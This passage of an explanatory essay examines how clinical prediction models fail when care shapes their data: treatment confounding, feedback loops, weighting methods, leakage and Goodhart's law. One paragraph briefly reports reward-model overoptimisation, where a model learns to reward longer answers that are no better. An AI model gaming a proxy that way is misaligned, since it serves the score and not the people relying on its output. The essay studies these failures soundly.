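The radiotherapy centre is in the top row. The results don't depend on how accurate the model was beforehand, so a high AUROC in external validation doesn't rule out harm. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

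The table has limited practical use, since doctors seldom treat everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for working out whether a model did harm after a hospital adopted it without proper testing. But the danger is realistic. They cite as an example the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis.

### What calibration reveals

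A check of calibration would have caught the change at the radiotherapy centre. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would die within a year, and 80% now do. For patients with inputs x, the change in risk is:

new risk − old risk = (new share treated − old share treated) · [r₁(x) − r₀(x)]

Here r₁(x) and r₀(x) are the risks with and without treatment. For fast-growing tumours, the change is (0 − 1) · (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.3, or 30 percentage points. It is zero only if doctors treat these patients as often as before or the treatment does not affect their risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is not useful for treatment decisions.

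That conclusion holds for the outcome the model predicts, but a treatment can have other effects. The paper's example assumes that radiotherapy has no effect on survival in patients with slow-growing tumours. If the centre had stopped treating those patients instead, their survival would have stayed at 70% and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 1,000 people would have avoided the side effects.

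Stable calibration does not prove that a model is safe either. When different kinds of patient share the same score, some can gain from the new policy while others lose, and the changes in their outcomes can cancel out, leaving calibration unchanged. This cannot happen in the proof, where each score belongs to only one kind of patient.

A hospital that finds poor calibration may retrain the model. At the radiotherapy centre, the retrained model would predict an 80% risk of death for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is accurate under the new policy and seems to justify that policy.

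*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of such a cycle with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a chance of at least 10%, so these patients don't get it, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that it could now save some patients with this condition.

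*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A prediction of death that leads doctors to refuse ECMO is of the second kind if the patient would have died even with ECMO. The record looks the same whether or not ECMO would have saved the patient, so doctors cannot learn from it whether they were right to refuse.

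### A useful warning that looks like a false alarm

Good predictions can also lead doctors to prevent the predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall that low, and the warning looks wrong.

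Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 60% risk of low blood pressure and another 900 a 5% risk. Both figures are correct before doctors see the warnings, so 60 of the high-risk patients and 45 of the others develop it. Doctors then start treating all 100 high-risk patients immediately, and only 10 of them develop it. Early treatment has protected 50 patients, but 90 of the 100 warnings now look like false alarms, and the AUROC has fallen from 0.76 to 0.54.

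*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes how doctors' responses to a model change the data it relies on. Lenert and colleagues observe that the better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. A hospital that judged the sepsis warnings by their AUROC might therefore switch them off even if they were helping patients.

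Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could help explain poor results such as the AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. They give no evidence that it happened there, and it could have done so only if doctors acted on the alerts and prevented many cases. An alert can also add cases to the record. If it prompts doctors to order a culture and give antibiotics, a patient with failing organs may be recorded as a sepsis case under Sepsis-3, and the alert will then count as correct.

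To interpret a falling AUROC, a hospital needs to know what doctors did after each prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently doctors follow a model's recommendations. If doctors usually follow them, the fall may be a sign of success. If they ignore the model, its effect on treatment can't explain the fall.

### Retraining and using several models

Retraining the model that warns of low blood pressure would make it worse. In the new records, only 10% of the high-risk patients develop low blood pressure, so the retrained model gives them a 10% risk. If the hospital treats patients early only when their predicted risk is above 20%, these patients no longer qualify, and 60 of the next 100 develop low blood pressure. Retraining on those records would raise the predicted risk back to 60%, so the hospital would resume early treatment and the cycle would repeat.

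Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in the first five days after admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The researchers varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked.

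| Simulated use | Result |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a model of death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% specificity |
| The hospital uses a model of kidney injury, then creates a model of death | The new model loses 8% to 15% specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. Vaid and colleagues measured it at the threshold where the model flags 90% of patients with the outcome. If specificity fell from 80% to 60%, for example, false alarms among 1,000 surviving patients would rise from 200 to 400.

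The second row shows how a model that improves care can distort what a later model learns. If warnings of kidney injury help doctors save patients with failing kidneys, a new model that predicts death will learn that failing kidneys are less dangerous than they would be without the warnings, much as the pneumonia models underestimated the danger of asthma.

The ranges are wide because the results depend on the assumed treatment effects and on how often doctors follow the models, which hospitals rarely know in advance, as Vaid and colleagues acknowledge. The study shows what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting, and they suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model has influenced care. Lenert and colleagues also doubt that refitting is always the best response, and want developers to include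 treatment in the model.

### Choosing which risk to predict

A developer can account for treatment by predicting the risk under a stated treatment instead of the risk under usual care. At the radiotherapy centre, such a model would have predicted a one-year risk of death of 80% without treatment and 50% with it for fast-growing tumours, and 30% either way for slow-growing ones. These risks stay the same when the centre changes its policy, but they would change if the treatment or the patients did.

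The benefit of treatment is the difference between a patient's risk without it and their risk with it. Arno and Demeester (2025), in *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records*, point out that a patient at high risk may benefit less than one at lower risk. Ranking patients by their untreated risk can still work well when risk and benefit rise together. If a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a third, it lowers a 30% risk by 10 percentage points but a 6% risk by only 2. Arno and Demeester note that ranking by risk can also be competitive with estimating benefit directly when a dataset is too small to estimate benefit reliably.

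Developers also have to decide how to handle treatment that starts after the prediction. Suppose that, of 100 people starting dialysis, 30 die within ten years without ever receiving a kidney transplant. Another 40 receive one, and 10 of those later die. A developer could predict any of the following:

- The risk of death under usual care, including deaths after a transplant, is 40%.
- The risk of dying or receiving a transplant is 70%.
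- The risk of dying before any transplant is 30%.
- The risk of death if nobody received a transplant is unknown, because these counts do not show how many of the 40 would have died without one.

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that developers should choose the quantity that fits the decision. Someone deciding whether to have a transplant needs to compare their risk with and without one, and the first three figures provide neither risk.

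### Treatment that starts after the prediction

Restricting the data to people who are untreated at the start does not give their untreated risk, because many begin treatment later. Sperrin and colleagues call this treatment drop-in. As an invented example, 1,000 people have the same inputs at the start, and none takes a statin. A year later, at a check-up, 400 have developed worse cholesterol and blood pressure, and 600 are stable. Doctors then prescribe statins to most of the people who have got worse:

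| State at the check-up | Start a statin | Later heart attacks among them | Stay untreated | Later heart attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 300 | 60 (20%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Stable | 60 | 3 (5%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |

Assume that chance alone decides who gets a statin among people in the same state, and that nobody has a heart attack before the check-up. If nobody took a statin, 40% of the 400 and 10% of the 600 would have a heart attack. That is 220 of the 1,000 people, so the untreated risk is 22%.

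A developer who ignores the statins finds 157 heart attacks among 1,000 people, or 15.7%. Leaving out everyone who started a statin makes the estimate even worse, with 94 heart attacks among 640 people (14.7%), because the people who remain are mostly the stable ones. Adding the check-up result to the model's inputs can't solve the problem, because nobody knows that result when the model makes its prediction.

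### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to untreated people of the kind that doctors usually treated. It works as follows:

1. State the treatment and the starting point. Here the developer wants the risk if a person takes no statin from the moment of prediction onwards.
2. List everything that influenced both the doctors' decision and the outcome, including measurements taken after the start. Here that is the person's state at the check-up.
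3. Estimate each person's chance of staying on the stated treatment, given these facts. The chance of remaining without a statin is 100/400 = 25% for people who got worse and 540/600 = 90% for stable people.
4. Stop counting people when they depart from the stated treatment, in this case when they start a statin.
5. Weight everyone who remains by 1 divided by their chance of remaining. People who got worse receive a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, and stable people receive a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11.
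6. Train the prediction model on the weighted data, using only inputs that were available at the start.

After weighting, the 100 untreated people who got worse stand for 400, and their 40 heart attacks count as 160. The 540 stable people stand for 600, and their 54 heart attacks count as 60. The estimate is 220/1,000, or 22%, which is correct.

When doctors can start treatment at any of several visits, the developer multiplies the chances at each visit:

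wᵢ = 1 / [p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T]

Here p_t is the person's chance of keeping to the stated treatment at visit t, given their history and that they have kept to it so far. Someone with a chance of 90% at one visit and 50% at the next has a weight of 1/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.2.

Developers can also model the outcomes directly. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two simple ways to do this. One is to train separate models on treated and untreated patients and subtract their predictions. The errors in the two predictions can add up. If one is 3 points too high and the other 3 points too low, the estimated benefit is wrong by 6 points. The other way is to train a single model with treatment as an input, but a penalty on large weights can shrink the estimated effect of treatment to zero. Doubly robust methods combine a model of the outcome with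 a model of who gets treatment, and in large samples they give the right answer if either model is correct.

### Testing a prediction about a treatment the patient did not get

A patient either gets a treatment or doesn't, so the record never shows both outcomes. This makes the usual test on held-out patients misleading. In the statin example, a model that correctly predicts an untreated risk of 22% would appear to overestimate, because only 15.7% of the test patients have a heart attack, while a model that predicts 15.7%, the risk under usual care, would look perfect.

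The solution is to weight the test patients too. The developer keeps only those who followed the stated treatment, weights them as in training, and compares the predictions with the weighted share who had the outcome. Here that share is 22%, so the correct model passes. The developer can also use these weights to calculate an AUROC.

A hospital may also want to know whether following a model's recommendations would improve outcomes overall. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, measure this with the policy value, the average outcome if every patient received the treatment that a policy π recommends. One way to estimate it is:

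V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[Aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] · Yᵢ / P(Aᵢ | xᵢ)

The term 1[Aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] is 1 if the patient actually received the recommended treatment and 0 otherwise, so the sum uses only patients whose treatment matched the policy. Suppose a policy recommends statins at the check-up for everyone who has got worse and for nobody else. The matching patients are the 300 treated people who got worse, who had 60 heart attacks, and the 540 untreated stable people, who had 54. The estimated heart attack rate under the policy is (60/0.75 + 54/0.9)/1,000 = 14%, compared with 15.7% under the doctors' actual decisions.

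Tjandra and colleagues recommend further checks on the method itself. Researchers can invent a treatment that has no effect, add it to the data and see whether the method wrongly finds an effect. They can run the same test on a real treatment that experts know does not affect the outcome. They can also compare several methods, since an estimate that changes sign between methods deserves little trust. But a method can pass all these checks and still misestimate the effect of the treatment being studied.

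### What the records have to contain

Weighting works only if the records include the reasons for treatment that also affect the outcome. If the check-up results were missing from the statin data, the developer would know only that 640 of 1,000 people stayed untreated. Everyone would get the same weight, and the estimate would be 14.7% again. A weighted test on similar patients would also give 14.7%, so the wrong model would pass no matter how many patients the data included.

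Researchers can look for missing reasons by asking doctors how they decide on treatment. They can also run a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to reverse the conclusion. If a modest difference in frailty would reverse the conclusion, the estimate should not guide treatment.

Sometimes the reasons for a treatment decision appear only in doctors' notes. Many developers turn notes into embeddings, but an embedding may lose the detail that explains the decision, such as a cough or a fever. Arno and Demeester therefore ask experts to mark these facts in the training patients' notes. Their method uses the marked facts to correct for confounding during training, then learns to predict benefit from the embeddings and the rest of the record, so new patients' notes need no marking. It did better than the alternatives on data with simulated treatment effects.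 On real records, different methods selected substantially different patients for treatment, so the choice of method matters, but this comparison doesn't show which selection was best.

The data must also have overlap (also called positivity). Suppose doctors had given statins to 396 of the 400 people who got worse. The four untreated people would each have a weight of 100, and one more heart attack among them would raise the estimated risk for the whole group by 10 percentage points. If doctors had treated all 400, there would be no untreated people to weight.

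Tjandra and colleagues suggest checking overlap by training a model to predict who gets treatment. If the model predicts treatment very well, overlap is poor, because doctors almost always make the same decision for the same kind of patient. The model's AUROC is only a rough guide to overlap. In the statin example, a person's state at the check-up predicts treatment with an AUROC of 0.84, yet a quarter of the people who got worse stayed untreated, which is enough for weighting to work. A safer check is to look for groups whose chance of treatment is close to 0% or 100%.

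Finally, the treatment needs a clear definition. If "statin" covers both low and high doses, the predicted benefit is an average that may fit neither. Tjandra and colleagues warn that adjusting for dose as if it were a confounder can hide the treatment's effect, so researchers should include dose in the treatment's definition. The methods also assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. That assumption fails for infections that spread within a hospital, because treating one patient can protect others.

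The radiotherapy centre could not have used any of these methods on its original records, because everyone in them had received radiotherapy. It could have noticed the harm soon after the change by comparing survival for each tumour type before and after. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such monitoring in some cases but warn that other changes in care over the same period can distort the comparison. Predictions at the centre became more accurate as more patients died, and they criticise American and European regulators' guidance for concentrating on accuracy.

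### Causal machine learning and randomised trials

Gutman and colleagues are optimistic about recommending treatments with causal machine learning, which uses machine learning to estimate the effects of treatments. They aim only for better average outcomes than current practice, and do not expect to estimate the benefit correctly for every patient. They restrict their approach to a single decision at a well-defined time, with few options. If the plausible range for a patient's benefit includes both help and harm, the model makes no recommendation.

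They applied it to patients with acute heart failure who developed kidney injury in hospital. Doctors struggle to choose a dose of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for these patients. The results suggest that following the recommendations would improve outcomes. But this estimate comes from observational records, so it depends on those records including every important reason for the doctors' choices. Making no recommendation in uncertain cases reduces the danger from unrecorded reasons, but the researchers still have to decide how much of this hidden confounding to allow for.

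Tjandra and colleagues want researchers to treat such results as hypotheses to test in later trials, not as findings. Balcarcel and colleagues take a position in between, favouring predictions of risk under a stated treatment, ideally from trial data, but accepting observational data if researchers adjust properly for confounding.

These papers largely agree on the assumptions but differ on how much to do before testing them in a trial. The more cautious view is right when a recommendation would take an established treatment away from patients, because a missing confounder could lead to deaths. It is less compelling when doctors already choose between two accepted treatments with little evidence to guide them. Even then, a hospital should compare outcomes with and without the recommendations before relying on them.

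Two kinds of randomised trial can help. One is a trial of the treatment, which randomly assigns patients to receive it or not. This removes the confounding and creates the missing overlap between treated and untreated patients. A hospital needs this trial if its records contain no comparable untreated patients, or if an unrecorded reason for treatment could plausibly reverse the result.

A trial of the model assigns some doctors, wards or hospitals to use it and others to work without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial the best way to show that a model is safe to use, and Cooper and colleagues suggested something similar for the pneumonia models in 1997. A trial tests the whole process, including whether doctors follow the predictions. Assigning whole wards or hospitals keeps doctors from applying what they learn from the model to patients in the comparison group. Balcarcel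 and colleagues warn that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. When a trial isn't feasible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies.

A model that only forecasts how many beds a hospital will need requires neither kind of trial. The radiotherapy centre needed a trial of the treatment, but a small one would have been enough. Among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours in each arm, about 50 would have survived the year with radiotherapy and about 20 without it, a difference much too large to attribute to chance.

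## What the cases share and where Goodhart's law applies

In all these cases, a model learned a correlation that depended on how doctors or hospitals worked. This became a problem when someone wanted to use the model to change that work, or to assess patients nobody had yet examined or treated. The cases differ in where care affected the data, which determines what could correct the model.

### Four places where care enters the data

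Care can change the outcome, supply the model's inputs, define the label, or determine which patients and images the dataset contains. In the diagrams below, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

When care changes the outcome, the patient's condition affects the outcome by two routes:

- condition → outcome
- condition → treatment → outcome

Asthma directly raises the risk of death from pneumonia, but it also lowers that risk through the treatment asthmatics receive. A model trained on the records learns only the combined effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model's prediction also influences treatment, so it affects the outcomes on which the hospital will later retrain the model.

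When care supplies the inputs, the input and the outcome share a cause:

- illness → doctor's suspicion → order, chest drain or ink → input
- illness → outcome

Giving a healthy person a blood test at 4 a.m. would raise the model's score without making that person any more likely to die.

When care defines the label, the label has a cause other than illness, and that cause also affects the inputs:

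- illness → label
- access to care → label
- access to care → past visits and spending → input

A model can therefore predict the label fairly well from access to care alone.

When care decides which images the dataset contains, the appearance of an image can reveal how ill the patient was:

- severity → hospital, ward or scanner → appearance of the image
- severity → diagnosis

Doctors' choices can also keep patients out of the data altogether, as when only people who had a catheterisation have a result.

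Some cases belong in more than one group. In the first Epic Sepsis Model, a doctor's suspicion of sepsis affected both an input, the antibiotic order, and the onset time in the label. Removing the order from the inputs would not have changed the label. The asthma pattern may also depend partly on which patients were in the data, if doctors admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia.

### The cases side by side

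The word in brackets shows the main place where care enters the data. The last column names the people the model would harm if a hospital relied on it.

| Case | Learned correlation | Why it held in the record | What change breaks it | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (outcome) | Asthma goes with survival | Asthmatics probably got faster or more intensive care | Sending asthmatics home | Asthmatics who need hospital care |
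| Radiotherapy (outcome) | Fast-growing tumours go with early death | These tumours killed sooner even with treatment | None: withholding treatment strengthens it | Patients with fast-growing tumours |
| Laboratory orders (inputs) | A test at night goes with death | Night tests were mostly for patients already in hospital or very ill | Testing everyone routinely | Sick patients whom no doctor has thought to test |
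| First Epic Sepsis Model (inputs and label) | Antibiotic orders go with sepsis | Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect it | Using the score before any order | Patients whose sepsis nobody suspects |
| Chest drains (inputs) | A drain goes with a collapsed lung | Drains are the usual treatment | Using the model on new arrivals | Patients with an untreated collapsed lung |
| Surgical ink (inputs) | Ink goes with melanoma | Doctors probably marked suspicious moles more often | Marking harmless moles | People who have a harmless mole removed |
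| Health spending (label) | Low past spending goes with low future spending | The health system spent less on equally ill Black patients | None: it remains true of spending | Black patients who miss out on extra help |
| Stroke codes (label) | Frequent use of care goes with stroke | Doctors diagnose more strokes in people they see often | Diagnosing strokes equally well in everyone | People who rarely see a doctor |
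| Hospital marks (collection) | The look of one hospital's images goes with pneumonia | That hospital X-rayed sicker patients | Using the model within one hospital or at a new one | Patients with pneumonia whose images look low-risk |

In two rows, nothing breaks the correlation. Those models do harm because hospitals use a correct forecast to answer a different question.

### Goodhart's footnote

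Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he stated his law in a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. According to the law, as repeated in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls the law as a "jocular footnote" and explains what prompted it. In 1970 he and his colleagues found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England used this finding to argue that it could drop its direct limits on bank lending and control the money supply through interest rates. The authorities changed the rules in 1971. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management*, in its 1984 reprint, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and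 at times unhappy".

Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, but it held for a narrower measure. Goodhart thinks the change of rules itself caused much of the breakdown by encouraging banks to compete for deposits with much higher interest rates, though critics blamed lax policy. He also noticed that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

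This is much like training a model under one treatment policy and using it under another. Goodhart points to the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships in past data depend on the policy in force at the time and so cannot show what a new policy will do.

The popular version of the law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits to Marilyn Strathern's later work on universities. This wording suggests people exploiting the measures used to judge them, an idea that *Building less-flawed metrics* attributes to the social scientist Donald Campbell. The same paper describes Goodhart's own point as a failure of inference when the rules change. Goodhart's version is more relevant here, because nobody in the clinical cases was trying to fool a model.

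### The four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. G(s) is how well a state of the world s meets the goal, and M(s) is its value on the proxy. The "regulator", whoever is choosing, sees only M and accepts the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. In medicine, s could be a patient whom a hospital selects by risk score, or a model that a developer selects by AUROC.

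Regressional Goodhart arises because the proxy contains random error:

M = G + ε

Selecting for a high M also selects for a high ε, so G is usually lower than M suggests. If G and ε are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, a state with M = 4 has an expected G of 2. This happens whenever a developer picks the best of many models on one test set, because the best score is probably partly due to chance. It does not explain the spending case, because random error would average out among equally ill patients, and the shortfall in spending on Black patients did not.

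*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this variant is not Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect from the start and selecting high values does not make it any worse. The objection is sound by Goodhart's own wording, which requires a regularity to collapse.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where its relationship with the goal differs from the one in ordinary data. The original relationship may have been too simple, or based on too few observations, to describe the extremes. Alternatively, a different process may take over there:

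G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

The intensive-care curve for creatinine has the same shape as extremal Goodhart but a different cause. The risk of death rises with creatinine, then falls at levels where doctors may have started dialysis. The records already contained patients on both sides of the point where the risk starts to fall, and nobody had pushed creatinine to new levels by selecting for it.

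Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of choosing sites for windmills with a model of wind speed. If someone builds enough windmills in one area, they slow the wind and the model no longer applies. The action can affect three things:

- A shared cause of the proxy and the goal. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills weakens the correlation between their scores on two tests.
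- A step between the goal and the proxy.
- The proxy itself, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.

Causal Goodhart fits the clinical cases best. A hospital that sends asthmatics home because their predicted risk is low removes the treatment that probably kept it low, much as the windmills slow the wind. The radiotherapy centre also changed the treatment its forecast depended on. A hospital that starts testing everyone on arrival does something similar to changing the grades, though not on purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal Goodhart doesn't require misunderstanding the original relationship, so it can affect even a perfectly calibrated model.

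Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals causes the correlation between the proxy and the regulator's goal to collapse. They may exploit the regulator's choice of proxy independently or respond to a reward the regulator offers. Manheim and Garrabrant call the response to a reward a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. None of the clinical cases is adversarial. Surgeons who draw on a patient's skin, for example, aren't trying to influence a neural network's output.

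### Whether the shortcuts are Goodhart failures

There is a good argument that these cases are instances of Goodhart's law. Training selects the settings with the lowest average error on past records, and that error is a proxy for usefulness to doctors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) counts overfitting as an instance of the law, along with many standard measures such as accuracy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) similarly argues that an AI system's high score on a fixed test cannot show how it will perform when the data change. *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning* cites a skin-cancer model that learned from surgical ink as an example of a medical problem badly translated into an optimisation problem.

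*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of what it calls causal Goodhart. If informative written answers tend to be both better and longer, a model trained to score answer quality may learn to reward length. Selecting the answers it scores highly will then produce longer answers that are no better. A clinical model comes to rely on doctors' orders in the same way, with a blood-test order in place of length and severe illness in place of informativeness. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, likewise include confounding among the causal structures that can make a proxy diverge from its goal.

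Manheim and Garrabrant classify it differently. They say that if the regulator overlooks a shared cause but selects without intervening, the result can be regressional or extremal Goodhart but not causal. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to classify confounding. It matters more to developers whether either optimising the model or acting on its predictions made the correlation fail.

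Most of the shortcuts did not arise because people optimised a proxy too hard. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as people optimise a proxy harder. But in the pneumonia project, even the less accurate methods learned the asthma pattern, so optimising less would not have avoided the problem.

The experiment by Zech and colleagues with five training sets looks more like Goodhart's law, because the network's AUROC rose on the training hospitals while it fell in Indiana. But a shift between hospitals explains the result more directly, since they changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals, not how hard they trained the network.

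*How to Design AI for Social Good* distinguishes two risks to a predictive system: manipulation of its input data and too much reliance on indicators that do not cause the outcome. It discusses Goodhart's law only under manipulation, but most of the clinical shortcuts are examples of the second risk. A bad label is also wrong from the start, before anyone manipulates the data. *Burying the Lead* examines published designs for clinical tools and finds that developers who choose a label because the data are available can end up with a tool that cannot serve its clinical goal. Some then adopt a different goal to justify continuing.

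The more specific descriptions are also more useful, because each suggests a different correction. To correct confounding by treatment, developers need data on why doctors chose the treatment. If a label depends on access to care, they need a better label. If a model recognises hospitals, they need training images in which the hospital does not predict the diagnosis. A developer cannot tell from the term "Goodhart's law" which of these to try, so it is a poor name for a correlation that was already misleading before anyone used the model.

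### Acting on predictions

Goodhart's law is more helpful once predictions start to change treatment, because even a model without shortcuts can then fail. It has to apply to the right measure, though, which at the radiotherapy centre was the AUROC. The correlation between tumour type and death grew stronger there instead of collapsing, but a higher AUROC no longer meant better care for patients.

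The opposite happens when a warning works. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, patients who would have been infected are not, and the model's correct predictions look wrong, as the warnings of low blood pressure did. The correlation between prediction and infection collapses, as Goodhart would expect, but in this case because the treatment succeeded.

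A hospital could measure the model's accuracy properly by hiding its predictions for a random sample of patients. According to the same paper, this becomes ethically difficult once doctors rely on the model, because the patients in the sample may get worse care. Without such a sample, a hospital that rewards its staff for keeping the AUROC high could discourage them from acting on good warnings.

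### Payments and quality targets

Goodhart's law also applies when money or a hospital's reputation depends on what staff record. Hennessy and Goodhart model a situation in which an analyst trains a model on honest data and publishes it, and people then alter their inputs to get a higher prediction. Suppose an input has a positive weight β, and raising it by an amount a costs a person ½ca², where c sets how expensive manipulation is. The person gains βa from the higher prediction, so the best choice is:

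a = β / c

This raises the prediction by β²/c. With c = 4, a weight of 2 inflates the prediction by 1, and a weight of 4 inflates it by 4. People therefore have the most reason to manipulate the inputs with the largest weights. A penalty on large weights also reduces the inflation. If the analyst knows c, subtracting the expected inflation makes the predictions correct again, but people still put effort into manipulation that no longer gains them anything.

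Payments can distort clinical records before anyone trains a model on them. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a certain disease, and doctors enter its code for 60 of them. An insurer then starts paying more for patients with the code, and doctors now enter it for 95 of the sick patients and 15 healthy ones, 110 in all. Compared with the new codes, a model trained on the older records seems to underestimate the disease by almost half. A retrained model predicts nearly twice as much disease as the old one, although nobody's health has changed. The payment has also done some good, because the records now miss only 5 sick patients instead of 40.

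Quality targets can have similarly mixed effects. *Beyond Targets* discusses a six-hour target for stays in New Zealand's emergency departments, which was meant to prevent inappropriately long waits. It notes that studies of such targets have found both real improvements and harmful side effects. If staff moved patients to a ward just before the limit, a model trained to predict long stays would partly learn how the hospital met its target. SEP-1, the sepsis definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, could have the same problem, because a hospital has a reason to change how its staff document the signs used to judge the hospital.

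If, as Goodhart observed of central banks, the measures that institutions rely on most are the first to fail, then the use of diagnosis codes that affect payment should change more after a new payment rule than the use of payment-neutral codes for similar diseases. Comparing the two, alongside laboratory results from routinely tested patients, could help separate a change in coding from a change in illness.

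## Checking records and inputs before deployment

Developers and hospitals can find many of these problems by examining the data and asking what doctors will use the prediction for, without looking inside the model. Yang and colleagues propose that, before deployment, they ask whether the information behind the model's performance exists when doctors most need help, and whether anyone has adequately tested the model under conditions where that information is different or missing. They argue that developers and hospitals can't answer either question with leakage checks, overall accuracy or external validation.

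They distinguish four concerns about clinical records:

1. Later information gets into an earlier prediction, which is temporal leakage.
2. Clinicians' judgement enters the inputs through orders and other actions.
3. Clinicians' judgement helps to determine what counts as the outcome, or when it occurred.
4. Treatment changes the outcome.

Correct timestamps rule out temporal leakage but not other spurious correlations. To see how to check for those, suppose a hospital wants a model that estimates, every hour, each ward patient's chance of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, so that a specialist nurse can visit the patients at highest risk.

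### The decision and its moment

The developers first write down who will act on the prediction, for which patients and at what stage of care. Here the nurse's visit is most useful before anyone is worried about the patient, so the model has to work before a doctor orders urgent tests or asks for an intensive-care opinion.

Yang and colleagues recommend using a model that needs such orders only at a later stage of care. At that stage, it could help the nurse decide which referred patients to see first.

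### Rebuilding what was visible

The developers then reconstruct each patient's record as it stood at each past prediction time. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 5:20 a.m. and the result appears in the record at 6:25. A prediction at 6:00 can use the fact that someone took a sample, but not the result. If the database files the result under 5:20, the developers may give it to the model by mistake.

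Diagnosis codes often cause this error because American hospitals finalise them after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV to train three models to predict death in hospital from only the codes for the same stay. The best model had an AUROC of 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used much of the rest of the record. The codes most strongly associated with death included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which come too late for a useful warning.

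Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an event during a hospital stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that same stay, although MIMIC's documentation warns against it. The review does not show how much the codes inflated each study's results, and the error may be more or less common in studies that use other databases.

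Deleting the obvious codes by hand would not solve the problem. One of the three models also relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be more likely to document such minor problems when a patient is stable. Using only the codes marked "present on admission" does not help either, because hospitals add that mark after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by the time the record system stored each item. Codes from earlier stays are safer if nobody has revised them since.

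*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a leak that comes from how developers divide up each stay. Suppose the developers of the ward model use records up to the moment of transfer for patients who went to intensive care, and up to discharge for everyone else. Only the second group's records include preparations for going home, so the model learns to associate those preparations with low risk. The developers can avoid this by choosing prediction times by the same rule for everyone, such as every hour from arrival on the ward.

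Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that had reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. They describe eight types of leakage. Besides temporal leakage, these include testing a model on its own training data and using inputs that give away the answer, such as blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. When they corrected the leakage in studies that predicted civil wars, complex models no longer did substantially better than logistic regression.

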